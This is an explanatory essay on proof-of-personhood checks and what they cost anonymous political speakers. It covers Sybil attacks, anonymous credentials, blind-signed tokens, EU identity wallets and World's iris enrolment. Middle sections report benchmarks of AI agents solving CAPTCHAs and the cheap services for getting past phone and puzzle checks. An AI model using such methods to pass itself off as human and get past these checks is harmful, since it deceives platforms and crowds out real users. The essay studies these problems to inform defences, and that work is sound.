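# Proof of personhood and its costs for anonymous political speech

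## Anonymous speech, fake accounts and what a personhood check proves

Proof of personhood is any method of showing an online service that an account belongs to a real, and usually unique, human being. Companies and governments want such methods because AI agents can now open accounts, post and argue much as people do. Suppose a civil servant in a procurement office has watched contracts go to a minister's relatives at inflated prices. For two years she has written about it on a public forum under an invented name, and some readers have come to trust that name. Then AI agents start to fill the forum with posts. Some praise the minister, others call the civil servant a bot, and newcomers cannot tell which accounts belong to people. The forum's owners announce that users must prove they are human. Whether she can go on writing depends on what proof they require.

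Automated accounts do flood forums. Digg, a site where users vote links up and down, reopened in open beta on 14 January 2026 and shut again on 14 March, TechSpot reported. According to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026), Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, described an influx of AI agents and automated accounts that undermined the site's voting. Staff had banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside detection tools, but "None of it was enough", as Slashdot quoted him. Digg had also failed to win users from larger rivals, so bots were only part of the reason it closed.

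### Who can link the account to a name

People use "anonymous" loosely. It helps to ask who could connect an account to a legal name.

Speech is anonymous when its audience cannot learn who the speaker is. An unsigned leaflet is anonymous, and its writer cannot build a reputation from one leaflet to the next. A pseudonym is a lasting name, other than the speaker's legal name, that can earn a reputation. The essay *Anonymity on the Internet* points out that a pseudonym lets readers recognise several messages as the work of one author, but also gives anyone hunting for that author several messages to combine. People believe the civil servant because of her two years of posts, but those posts are also the best evidence of who she is.

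A traceable pseudonym looks the same to readers as an untraceable one, but somebody, such as the forum, a phone company or a government office, holds a record of its legal owner and can disclose it. Sources disagree on whether speech under such a name is anonymous. *From Anonymity to Identification* (Froomkin 2015) reserves the word for speech that nobody can trace. The privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy applies it to any speech without a public link to a real name, treats traceability as a separate matter, and argues that anonymous speakers should stay traceable so that they can be unmasked for a compelling reason. The same post concedes that most people do not know how to be untraceable, and the civil servant is probably one of them. If the forum took a phone number when she joined, and her country registers SIM cards to their buyers, her pseudonym is already traceable.

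Political writers have long used pseudonyms. In the American abolitionist movement, writers who signed as "Magawisca" and "Zillah" pressed their allies about inequality inside the movement. George Kennan, then a senior American official, signed his influential 1947 essay on Soviet power "X". *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that anonymity lets people under oppressive regimes state opinions without fear of retribution. Whistleblowers use it against employers, and members of persecuted or stigmatised groups use it to speak about their lives without telling their neighbours. According to Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human*, people on the discussion site Reddit use pseudonyms to confess secrets, ask for advice on sensitive topics and blow the whistle.

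### One party, many accounts

Fake accounts were a problem for online forums before AI. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts that appear to belong to separate people, to win votes, fake a consensus or drown out an opponent. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Adler and colleagues call each fake person a sockpuppet.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied networks of computers that store or process data for one another. He proved that such a network cannot rule out one party posing as many unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. Participants in his model know one another only through the messages they send. Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself or rely on the word of participants it has already accepted.

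Testing means setting a task, such as a heavy computation, that one party could not do twice at once. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down, because the test must be easy enough for the weakest to pass. If a low-end phone must be able to pass, a machine a thousand times as powerful can pass a thousand times. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers take it one after another, the attacker can pass, free the resources and pass again under a new name, without limit.

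Vouching does no better in the model. If a newcomer needs q people to vouch for them, any q colluding attackers can admit as many invented participants as they like. Even a lone attacker with minimal resources can pose as a different newcomer to each group of q honest participants, if those participants do not coordinate their tests. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker gains 2,000 identities.

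Douceur lists the conditions that would close these gaps. All parties would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of attackers in the whole system. He judged that no large system could meet these conditions.

The authority in the theorem must keep a one-to-one match between parties and identities, but the proof doesn't require it to know or publish names. The authority can also be implicit, since a system that identifies machines by network address relies on whoever assigns the addresses. The proof doesn't cover people who can meet in person, and Douceur notes that schemes for establishing people's identities online generally depend on some direct interaction in the physical world. But a forum is in much the same position as the participant in his model. Although it controls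 its accounts, it knows them only by their messages, so it has to rely on someone else's count of people.

### Why the older filters gave way

For most of the web's history, sites counted users by network address, the number that identifies a connection, and treated each address as one person. This was always inexact, because a whole office can share an address and an attacker can route traffic through many. It also fell hardest on people who hide their address. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that users of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, are among those whom sites challenge most often. A visit to a site also no longer implies that a person made it. Porcelli, citing the security firm Thales, puts automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025. On the network of Cloudflare, which sits in front of a large number of websites, bots made 57.4%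 of requests for web pages in the week to 5 June 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining CAPTCHA*. These figures count programs that fetch pages, most of which never post anything, so they do not give the share of commenters who are fake.

When the address was not enough, sites added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program. In May 2025 the puzzles still seemed to work. In the benchmark *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of twenty modern types, and every AI agent scored far lower. By that December, Wang, Zhu and colleagues had tested seven models on 18 types of real-world CAPTCHA in *COGNITION* (2025). The models reliably solved the puzzles that depend on recognising something, at about the cost and speed of a human. Puzzles that need precise placement or several steps of spatial reasoning remained much harder.

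*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten families of interactive puzzle in a simulated browser. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles on clean pages, 79% on pages cluttered with decoys and 62% of the harder variants. In a stricter test on eight of the families, right answers were accepted only when the record of clicks and drags was consistent with genuine solving. Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 24%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score, 45%.

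That stricter test may keep the CAPTCHA useful for a while on some sites, but it protects a forum poorly. A program that succeeds 45% of the time gets through within three tries about 83% of the time, if the tries are independent, and the labs have already released stronger models than the ones in the test. Attackers have never needed AI for this anyway. Rijo reports that the solving service 2Captcha advertises ordinary image puzzles at $0.50 to $1.00 per thousand, with human workers as a fallback behind the software. A hired worker passes any test of being human, then passes it again for the next account, for a tenth of a cent each time. This is the sequential loophole in Douceur's proof. The burden falls on honest users. In a 2023 study with 1,400 participants that Rijo describes, people were 50% to 84% accurate on distorted text, while software was close to 100%.

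Most platforms text a code to each new user, which in principle limits fake accounts by tying each one to a real SIM card. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index of the daily price of getting around this step in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The average verification cost eight US cents for Facebook, ten for X or Instagram and eleven for TikTok, according to bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* At that price, verifying ten thousand X accounts would cost about $1,000.

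In October 2025 police in Austria, Estonia and Latvia broke up a network that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reported that Europol believes the network's customers had opened more than 49 million accounts. An attacker can therefore pass a phone check for ten cents with a rented number, while a civil servant who posts anonymously may be identified because she gives her own.

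### What a check can prove

Services are therefore looking for stronger checks. The candidates prove quite different things and can be ranked from weakest to strongest. The table shows what each one establishes when it works as intended.

| What the check is meant to show | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched a device | Passkey prompt | How many other accounts the same hand has opened |
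| A person is present | CAPTCHA | Whether a program or a hired solver did the puzzle |
| A unique person is present | Iris credential | Who the person is, and whether the holder has lent it out |
| A named person is present | Passport upload | Whether the document is genuine and belongs to the sender |

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer stores and uses after its owner gives a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. Reddit announced checks for suspicious accounts in March 2026 and would start with passkeys. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in an interview that a face or fingerprint prompt proves a person is there "or gets you pretty far", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*. In its written announcement, the company said only that a passkey shows "a human probably did something", without proving individuality,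 according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. The written claim is more reliable, because one person can use the same sensor for fifty accounts in a morning.

The CAPTCHA was built to show that a person is present, but on the evidence above it no longer does. A solved puzzle now proves less than a passkey does, because software can solve it too. Remote checks in general have this problem. Adler and colleagues count selfies with an ID and live video calls among the methods that capable AI can defeat, and they expect a dependable check to include an offline step, such as appearing in person once or having someone validate a physical document.

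An iris credential is meant to limit each person to one credential. The company-run project World scans a person's iris with a purpose-built device, and the person can then prove to a site, without giving a name, that they are enrolled. Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million people verified. A Sybil attack relies on one person posing as many, so this is the lowest level of check that directly addresses the forum's problem. The limit applies only within each issuer, the body that checks a person and hands out the credential, so someone who enrols with three issuers can have three credentials.

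A passport upload gives a forum each member's name, which the forum does not need to count people. A forum that knows its members are distinct can already limit each to one account and keep out those it has banned. The name lets the forum hold members responsible, and the record of it makes every pseudonym on the site traceable. Reddit calls government ID the least secure and least private option, and says it uses such checks because countries such as Britain and Australia require them. The upload can also prove less than it appears to, because AI can fake the photograph.

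No level of personhood check establishes who wrote the words. Porcelli says that under his own proposal, a machine may still have written a page that a verified person vouches for.

There are five positions on what the forum should ask of the civil servant. The first would give each person a single anonymous credential, and the second would enrol people through biometrics. The third relies on vouching and accepts many overlapping kinds of proof. The fourth would make accounts traceable by the authorities, and the fifth would not check speakers. The positions differ on how much AI-run accounts distort political debate, whether a verified speaker can stay unidentified, whether the checks keep machines out, who stops speaking or loses access because of them, and whether an optional check stays optional.

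## The case for one anonymous credential per person

Supporters of anonymous credentials expect identity checks to spread without them. Adler and colleagues, 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, Oxford and elsewhere, argued in August 2024 that AI-run accounts would become too lifelike to spot and too cheap to keep out. Platforms and governments with no better tool would then turn to identity checks, and could end up linking each person's legal name to a complete record of what that person does online. Two Chinese government bodies, the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration, had recently proposed a national system of roughly that kind. On this view, the old open forum cannot return, and a civil servant who wants to post anonymously will have to either pass a private check or upload her passport.

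Part of the prediction has come true, but because of laws about age rather than bots. Several US states require certain sites to verify their visitors' ages. According to research that Porcelli cites, one company handles the checks for more than 60% of the sites that verify. The checks often collect a face photo, a government ID and a record of which site the person is visiting, and other companies may also receive this data. These checks don't confirm the prediction, since they weren't introduced to stop bots, but they do show what sites buy when a check is compulsory and nobody insists on a private one.

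Adler and his co-authors instead want a personhood credential, a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a person. They based it on their belief that AI could not appear in person or forge strong cryptography. The cryptography depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody knew how to solve efficiently when they wrote. A credential therefore stays secure only as long as the problem behind it remains hard to solve.

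Some of the authors worked for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company that developed World's iris scheme. But the group endorses no particular system, and its members disagree about whether to base one on government documents, vouching or biometrics.

### Two requirements

To count as a personhood credential in their sense, a system must meet two requirements. The first is a credential limit. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and it either makes credentials expire or periodically checks that the original holder still has them, so that stolen and sold ones go out of use. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity. Each person has a service-specific pseudonym, an account code that stays the same at one service but differs from the person's codes at all others. Neither the services nor the issuer can match a person's codes, even if they all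 pool their records.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A government could enforce the limit by giving everyone one number to type into every site. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) explains why that would be dangerous. Anyone with two leaked databases that contain US Social Security numbers or Indian Aadhaar numbers can already match their records person by person. AI tools can now extract such numbers from scanned forms, and language models can memorise them from their training data. An issuer could instead protect anonymity by giving a credential to anyone who seemed human and keeping no records, but then one person could collect many credentials.

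Neither requirement calls for biometrics. An issuer can check an existing document, measure a part of the body, rely on people it already trusts to vouch for others, or combine these methods. For example, a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, and British Columbia already issues something similar.

Adler and colleagues also argue against a single issuer. People who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential, and the issuer would gain power over everyone else. But if people could collect credentials without limit, the credentials would not stop a Sybil attack. Adler and colleagues therefore favor several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person. One person could then open three accounts on a forum that accepts three issuers, which they consider tolerable compared with a hundred. A forum that wants strictly one account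 per human has to accept fewer issuers, or choose issuers that cannot enrol the same person, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

The choice of issuer matters a good deal to the civil servant because the government employs her. She could enrol with an issuer that has no tie to the government, if one exists and the forum accepts it.

### The account code, step by step

Adler and colleagues only sketch the cryptography, describing a public list of keys and a technique from electronic cash in which a unique code exposes any attempt to spend a coin twice. The simplest version needs a hash function, written H, which turns any input into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly recover an input from its code or find two inputs with the same code.

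Alice enrols first. Her phone picks a random number s, about 77 digits long, keeps it secret, and sends H(s) to the issuer. The issuer inspects her passport, checks that the passport number is not already on its list of used numbers, and adds it. Then it adds H(s) to a separate, public list with no name beside it. It does not need to record which passport went with which entry.

When Alice joins a forum, her phone computes an account code, H(s, forum), and sends it with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals only that a statement is true. The statement here is that she knows a number whose hash is on the issuer's list, and that hashing the same number together with the forum's name gives this code. The forum's server checks the proof, confirms that the code is new and opens an account.

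MPC-in-the-head, one of the methods the paper lists, can prove this without revealing s. The phone splits s into three random-looking pieces and carries out the whole calculation as though three people each held one piece and worked together. It seals a record of each person's work, and the forum chooses two of the three records to open. Two of the three pieces reveal nothing about s. But if the phone has cheated, at least one pair of records will be inconsistent, and the forum has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing that pair. Cheating therefore goes undetected in one round with a probability of at most 2/3, and in all of 219 rounds with a probability below one in 10³⁸.

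If Alice tries to open a second account, her phone has to use the same s, so H(s, forum) gives the same code as before and the forum refuses. The phone could pick a new number, but the hash of that number is not on the list, and the issuer will not add it because it has already marked her passport as used. If the forum bans her, it blocks the code, and she can return only with a credential from another issuer that the forum accepts.

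She also signs up to comment at a newspaper, where her code is H(s, newspaper). Suppose the forum holds the code 8c1f… and the newspaper holds 42d9…, and the two companies then compare their records.

| Who | What they hold | What they can work out |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | 8c1f… and Alice's posts | One enrolled person wrote them all |
| The newspaper | 42d9… and Alice's comments | One enrolled person wrote them all |
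| Both together | Both codes | Nothing more, since any enrolled person could be behind either code |
| Both, with the issuer's help | Both codes, the public list and Alice's passport number | That Alice enrolled, but not which codes are hers |

The last row holds even if the issuer breaks its promise and records that a particular H(s) belongs to Alice, because the issuer would need s to get from H(s) to an account code.

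The people on the list are Alice's anonymity set, meaning that any of them could be the speaker as far as an observer knows. She is well hidden if the list has two million people, but far less so if it has forty, even though the mathematics works just as well.

The design also depends on s being random. If s were computed from passport data, Alice could recover it after losing her phone, but the government, which also holds that data, could run the same calculation for every citizen until one result matched a forum code. A random s prevents this but has two drawbacks. Anyone who forces Alice to unlock her phone can recompute her code at every service, and if she loses the phone, an issuer that kept no record of which entry was hers cannot remove it. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes and short expiry dates, but acknowledge that an issuer that replaces credentials too readily weakens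 the one-per-person limit, since a person could report a loss and keep both credentials.

In a related design by Palakodety, users invent a set of identifiers and register a single hash that covers them all. They can then prove in zero knowledge that an identifier belongs to some registered, unrevoked set, and they may show a fresh identifier each time. This is better for privacy than the fixed code, but a forum that received a fresh identifier at every sign-up could not tell Alice's second account from someone else's first.

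A promise such as "nobody can link two uses" needs an exact definition before anyone can prove that a protocol keeps it. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (2026), by Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, formalises these designs, according to Porcelli. He lists both that framework and the original concept as undeployed.

Small services have started to offer something close to one anonymous credential per person. Nescio ID's *Real person on Bluesky* advertises a label for accounts on Bluesky, a social network. The user signs in and scans a passport or ID card with an app called ZKPassport, which also checks the user's face and sends on only a proof. People who subscribe to the label then see the words "Real person" on the account. Nescio ID keeps the account's public identifier and a random code that lets it refuse to label a second account for the same person. It promises not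 to keep a name, photo, birth date or document. In the United States, only a passport book works. Someone with two pseudonyms on Bluesky can get the label for only one of them.

### Blind-signed tokens and the European wallet

An older technique lets people prove something without revealing who they are. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum devised the blind signature, in which the signer does not see what they sign. He meant it for untraceable payments.

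An example with small numbers shows how it works. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 85. The issuer's private key is 11, and its public key is 3. Alice's phone needs a signature on a token, the number 46. It picks a random blinding number, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It then multiplies 46 by 8 to get 368, which leaves 28. The issuer receives 28, raises it to the power of 11 and returns the remainder, 12. The phone divides 12 by 2 to get 6, the signature on 46. Any site can check this with the public key, because 6 cubed is 216, which leaves 46.

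The issuer has seen the blinded token 28 and its signature 12, while the site sees the token 46 and its signature 6. The issuer cannot connect them, because almost any other token could have produced the same 28 with a suitable blinding number, such as a token of 28 with a blinding number of 1. Real keys have hundreds of digits, which makes signatures hard to forge. A breakthrough in factoring would let people forge tokens, but it would not reveal who had used the genuine ones.

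Privacy Pass, a published internet standard, brings such tokens to the web. An issuer signs a batch of tokens, and any site can check one without contacting the issuer. Its designers built it for Tor users, who kept having to solve puzzles to use sites, and Cloudflare and Apple have deployed it. Issuers vouch that somebody solved a puzzle or owns a genuine device, but not that a person is present.

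Porcelli would use European law to fill that gap. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer individuals a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials, by December 2026. The wallet contains a signed set of identity data that must be unique to one person within the country. The European Commission has written that proof of holding this data would be enough to indicate a human being, provided a rate limit prevents re-use. Each state therefore already runs the kind of authority that Douceur describes and that a forum lacks.

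Showing the wallet directly to every site would be a poor check because sites could recognise the same credential from one visit to the next, and from 24 December 2026 any service that asks a wallet for data must register. Porcelli therefore puts one issuer between the wallet and the web. Once per period, such as a month, Alice's browser asks the issuer for tokens. Her wallet proves that it holds valid identity data, without sending her name or birth date, and supplies a pseudonym created for this issuer. The issuer blind-signs a fixed number of tokens, k, and records only the pseudonym and the number of refills. Her browser then spends one token per session at each site that asks. The site checks that the signature is valid and that it has not seen the token before. The issuer signs everyone's tokens with the same key, because a separate key for Alice would distinguish her from other users.

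He claims five properties for the system and tests them against seven adversaries, who range from a merely curious site to the state.

| Property | What it means | Who can defeat it today |
|---|---|---|
| Admission by persons | Someone with state identity data vouches for every visit | A site that works with a dishonest issuer |
| No identity | Nobody learns who reads or publishes what | The state, which can learn who enrols, and anyone watching the network |
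| Unlinkability | Nobody can match two visits by one person | Anyone watching the network |
| Bounded multiplicity | One person is at most k visitors to a site in a period | A site that works with a dishonest issuer, and anyone who takes several pseudonyms |
| Delegation tolerance | A person may send a program within their own quota | Nobody, though a site cannot tell a delegated token from a rented one |

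Porcelli acknowledges several gaps. Current wallets let a user delete one pseudonym and get another, so a person can claim k more tokens each time. Network addresses still link visits unless the user browses through Tor. If Alice uses a token moments after collecting it, the issuer and the site can compare times to narrow down who she is, so her browser should collect tokens well before she needs them. If each country has its own issuer, a token reveals the holder's country. People without a wallet cannot take part, and a state can stop someone from getting more tokens by revoking their identity data.

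A forum also cannot use tokens to recognise returning visitors. It can demand a token at sign-up, but it cannot tell whether a new account belongs to somebody it banned yesterday. If an issuer gave each person 30 tokens a month, one person could open 360 accounts in a year. Porcelli accepts that comments, edits and votes need a pseudonym that the site can recognise and block.

His ideal version would bring back the account code. The wallet would produce a zero-knowledge proof and a pseudonym for each site, without an issuer in between. Phones can already generate this general kind of proof in under a second. But the published scheme still discloses at least one attribute, and the Commission's specifications for such proofs omit pseudonyms. The pseudonym in his version would also change each period, so a ban would lapse when the period ended.

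### Credibility for a speaker who stays hidden

So far the credential looks like the least bad of several checks, but it could also help people who speak anonymously. Adler and colleagues point out that readers might believe a statement from a verified account that they would otherwise dismiss because its origin is unknown. When the minister's defenders call the civil servant a bot, she can refute them today only by revealing something about herself, and each detail helps the people looking for her. With a credential, she could show that she is a person and reveal nothing more. This is the strongest free-speech argument for credentials, because it holds even if platforms never demand passports.

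The argument is limited because the proof shows only that she is a person. It doesn't show that she works in procurement or that her figures are right, and the minister's nephew can get the same badge. The paper notes that people could combine a personhood credential with others, such as proof of where they live. Proof that she works for the ministry would persuade far more readers, but it would shrink her anonymity set to the ministry's staff.

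Unofficial polls come closest to a real trial of one anonymous credential per person. A government can dismiss an online poll by calling the voters foreigners or bots, and voters fear that the government will identify them. Both problems would ease if voters could prove they hold a national passport without showing it, and could each vote only once.

Mark Feygin, an exiled Russian opposition leader and former lawyer to the punk band Pussy Riot, tried this in 2024 with an app called Russia2024. It used Freedom Tool, software from the company Rarimo. According to Rarimo's *Beyond State Control*, a phone reads the chip in a biometric passport, the software verifies the data, and the user gets an anonymous voting pass. Decential's *Banned Blockchain-Powered Polling App Launches Referendum to Challenge Putin’s Election* reported that the app launched during the presidential election in March and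 drew 15,000 downloads in its first 12 hours, before it was shut down. Feygin relaunched it in May, three days after Vladimir Putin's inauguration. The Next Web's *Pussy Riot lawyer launches blockchain-based poll to challenge legitimacy of Russian elections* (2024) presented the relaunch as a referendum for Russians who did not believe the vote had been fair.

Official results had given Putin 87% of the vote, a landslide that critics called stage-managed, according to Cryptonewz (2024). An unofficial poll would need a very large turnout to challenge that. The 15,000 early downloads were a modest start, but they don't show how many people voted, and Decential gave no count of the votes cast.

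Freedom Tool faced interference that did not involve breaking its cryptography, although Rarimo had promised apps "immune to interference". Lasha Antadze, a co-founder of Freedom Tool, told Decential that the Kremlin had restricted access to the first version and paid people to post bad reviews, and that a whistleblower had exposed the reviews. For the relaunch, his team let several voters share one phone so that people without the app could borrow a friend's.

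A deeper problem is that the Russian state issues the passports. Although a passport poll can hide voters from the government, the state could in principle swamp it by signing chips for citizens who do not exist, and the app could not detect them. Adler and colleagues identify the general danger of an issuer making fraudulent credentials for its own ends.

The official alternative gives voters good reason to want that secrecy. Russia's state online voting system also runs on a blockchain, a shared record that is supposed to be hard to alter, but the executive authorities control every computer that maintains it. Riddle Russia's *Why Russia's electronic voting system threatens electoral integrity worldwide* describes an unprotected table of votes and encryption logs that the organisers could have used to work out how each person voted.

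An Iranian app, Iranians Vote, later used the same software. According to AlexaBlockchain, the passport data never leaves the phone, and the app records votes on a public blockchain. In an interview for App Developer Magazine's *Blockchain voting from Iranians Vote and Freedom Tool*, Rarimo also announced a version for an election in Eastern Europe, backed by sitting members of parliament. In the long term, Feygin hoped to gauge what Russians think and base opposition policy on it. The early downloads suggest interest in this, at least among people willing to scan a passport for an opposition app.

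### What the authors concede about speech and power

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people using private credentials may still hold back because they fear their posts could be linked to their names, even where the cryptography rules this out. They consider perceived anonymity important alongside actual anonymity, above all for marginalised groups and people under heavy surveillance. Few users can check a zero-knowledge proof, and the paper does not settle how people without that expertise could confirm that an issuer keeps its promises.

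Credentials also don't stop other online tracking, so a browser or an advertising network can still identify a speaker. If credentials prove awkward to use, companies may steer people towards something easier but less private. If abuse continues among verified accounts, users may feel pressure to reveal more about themselves to seem trustworthy. Readers may also take people less seriously if they choose not to verify.

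The most serious concession is that a hostile state could silence credible dissent by keeping credentials from its people, or from particular groups. If enrolment needs special hardware, for instance, the state could block imports of that hardware. The credibility argument then works against dissidents, because the more readers rely on the credential, the more a government gains by withholding it.

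Power over the system could also become concentrated. Issuers may decide which uses to support, large platforms may decide which issuers to recognise, and both may put their own interests before those of users. Bans become harder to escape, which helps against trolls but hurts people who broke a rule by accident or were banned under a bad rule. Some existing schemes come with a cryptocurrency, which gives the issuer a financial stake in the people it enrols. A dishonest site could also trick users into uploading an ID by telling them they must do so to "renew" their credential.

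The proposed remedies are audits, open-source code, minimal storage, a right to have one's data erased, and democratic oversight of issuers and platforms. Most depend on courts and regulators being willing to act against the powerful. The civil servant has less reason than most people to expect that, because she is writing about a government whose minister steers contracts to relatives.

The paper also leaves open whether people should have a right to several verified pseudonyms. Suppose the civil servant writes about contracts in one part of the forum and about an illness in another. If she can have only one account, she has to give up one topic or write about both under the same name, where a colleague might connect the two. According to the paper, a site could allow up to three unlinked accounts per credential. Her phone would include a 1, 2 or 3 in the hash.

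## The case for biometric enrolment

The Russian and Iranian apps relied on passports, which governments control. Supporters of biometric enrolment would identify unique people by their bodies instead of their documents. Tools for Humanity develops the largest such project, World, formerly called Worldcoin.

People without identity papers, such as a refugee whom no state recognises or an activist whose government has cancelled her passport, can enrol by looking into a camera. According to Worldcoin's developer documentation, users do not have to give a name, email address or phone number. Biometrics also make it harder for one person to enrol twice. Dual nationals have two passports, and anyone can rent a second phone number for a few cents, but nobody can get a second pair of irises. A civil servant who writes about her government could also get her credential from an issuer that does not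 answer to that government.

Aid agencies face a similar problem. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison system designed for World and suggests that the Red Cross could use it too, since everyone should be able to apply for aid but nobody should collect it twice.

World chose irises because they produce few false matches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations often choose iris recognition for large populations for the same reason, according to Biometric Update. World concedes in its white paper that no biometric system can resist every fake, and it built its own scanner to make successful fakes expensive.

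### From the Orb to a World ID

The scanner, called the Orb, is a sphere about the size of a football. It photographs a person's face and both eyes, checks that a live person is present, and computes an iris code for each eye. To make the code, software measures the pattern of light and dark at many points on the iris and records each measurement as one of four types, using two bits. According to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another chapter of the white paper, changes in lighting barely affect the code.

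Each code has 12,800 bits. A second string, the mask, marks the bits that eyelashes or eyelids have spoiled. To compare two codes, the system ignores the spoiled bits and calculates a score, the share of the remaining bits that differ. Suppose two codes have ten bits each and the masks exclude two. If one of the remaining eight differs, the score is 0.125, and the codes probably come from the same eye. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their bits, much as two series of coin tosses would. World treats any score below a fixed threshold as a match.

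The system tries 31 slightly rotated versions of each code and checks both eyes. With 18 million people enrolled, checking one newcomer therefore requires about 1.1 billion comparisons. Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion comparisons a second, so the check would take about a quarter of a second.

No single operator should see the codes while this happens. The Orb splits each bit into random-looking numbers and sends them to different operators. In the simplest version that Bloemen and colleagues describe, there are three numbers, and dividing their sum by 65,536 leaves the original bit as the remainder. For example, a 1 could become 40,000, 20,000 and 5,537. Each of the three operators holds two of the numbers, which reveal nothing by themselves. The operators calculate the scores together and learn only whether the newcomer matches somebody. The design assumes that all three follow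 the instructions, and any two could rebuild every code by pooling their numbers.

If there is no match, the person receives a World ID, a credential on their phone. It proves membership much as Alice's secret number did, with a different account code at each service. The proof does not use the iris code, so someone who stole the iris database could learn who had enrolled but not what they had written.

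### What World keeps, and how that has changed

Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) states that the Orb holds the images for only a few seconds, sends a signed and encrypted copy to the user's phone, and then deletes its own. According to the policy, the company keeps nothing and the user "alone" has a copy. This is a fair description of what happens to the photographs. Whether it is also fair for the iris code depends on whether the numbers held by the operators count as a copy, because together they contain the whole code.

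| Data | Where it is | Who could get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of face and eyes | The user's phone | Anyone who can unlock the phone |
| Iris code | The user's phone, and in pieces with outside operators | Anyone who can unlock the phone, or two operators acting together |
| Secret behind the World ID | The user's phone | Anyone who can unlock the phone |

The first design was much less private. Tools for Humanity ran the server that compared iris codes, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, and users could let the company store their images. The Conversation pointed out that people had to trust the company to delete the scans or keep them safe. In the spring of 2024 World dropped the storage option and moved the images to the phone, which it calls Personal Custody. In May the Worldcoin Foundation (2024) announced that it had moved the iris codes to a system that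 splits them into pieces and had deleted the old codes.

Least Authority, a security firm that audited the system twice, reports in *World* that the second version raised the number of operators from two to three. By June 2025 the operators were outside World, and Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* named the engineering company Nethermind and universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States. A government that wanted the codes would now need the cooperation of two of these institutions, where it once needed only that of Tools for Humanity.

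Newer products use the face again. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) explains that World ID for Zoom compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. The comparison makes it harder to lend someone a World ID. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that one of World's draft specifications would send the user's face image to a protected area of a cloud server for matching. A forum could do without these checks, but it will have a reason to ask for them if people start renting out their credentials.

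### What people must trust at enrolment

*BioBind*, a design for linking a biometric check to the resulting credential, shows how a person could enrol twice even when every comparison is correct. If the system searches with one file and stores another, a cheat can submit a real scan for the search and a blank file for storage. The database then has no record of the cheat, who can enrol again. A cheat could also open two sessions at once. Neither search finds a match, because neither session has stored anything yet, so both produce a credential.

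Wang, Wu and Zhang prevent the swap by having the enrolment station sign a statement that both files come from one scan. They prevent the race by cancelling a session if the database has changed since that session's search. Both attacks succeeded in simplified models when the researchers removed these protections. The published papers on World's comparison system do not show that it has equivalent protections, but the researchers did not audit the live service.

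Even with these protections, people have to trust the station and whoever certifies it. A station that secretly kept its images would leak users' biometrics, and one that produced false codes could create identities for people who do not exist. Whoever controls the keys that certify Orbs therefore has a power much like that of the Russian state over passport chips. To address this, World has made much of the Orb's software public, and Tools for Humanity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine it. Biometric Update reported that three researchers spent six weeks on the review and found that the Orb collected little personal data and handled the iris code safely. They also identified four possible lines of attack. The review covered an earlier version, which still offered to store images.

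Even well-engineered biometric checks make errors. In a test that used faces, volunteers who deliberately changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. At that rate, someone would have about an even chance of getting a second credential within 38 tries, if the tries were independent. The researchers therefore want staff at the enrolment station to limit attempts. Irises are harder to disguise than faces, so the rate for World, which scans irises, may be much lower.

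### Why uniqueness gets harder with scale

A phone that recognises its owner makes one comparison, but World has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, and any of those comparisons could produce a false match. If two different people match by accident with probability p, and N people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

At a false-match rate of 1 in 10 billion, for example, a system with 18 million people enrolled would wrongly refuse a newcomer 0.18% of the time, and one with 8 billion would do so 55% of the time. The chance that any two people in the database falsely match grows even faster. *Searching for Doppelgangers* compares this to the puzzle of shared birthdays. At the same false-match rate, that chance passes 50% at about 118,000 people.

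World's white paper gives three published or estimated error rates for a single eye. It put World's own performance at the time close to the first, from John Daugman, a leading researcher on iris recognition. The table applies the formula to each rate, on the assumption that errors in the two eyes are independent. The results depend heavily on whether the system refuses a newcomer when either eye matches or only when both do.

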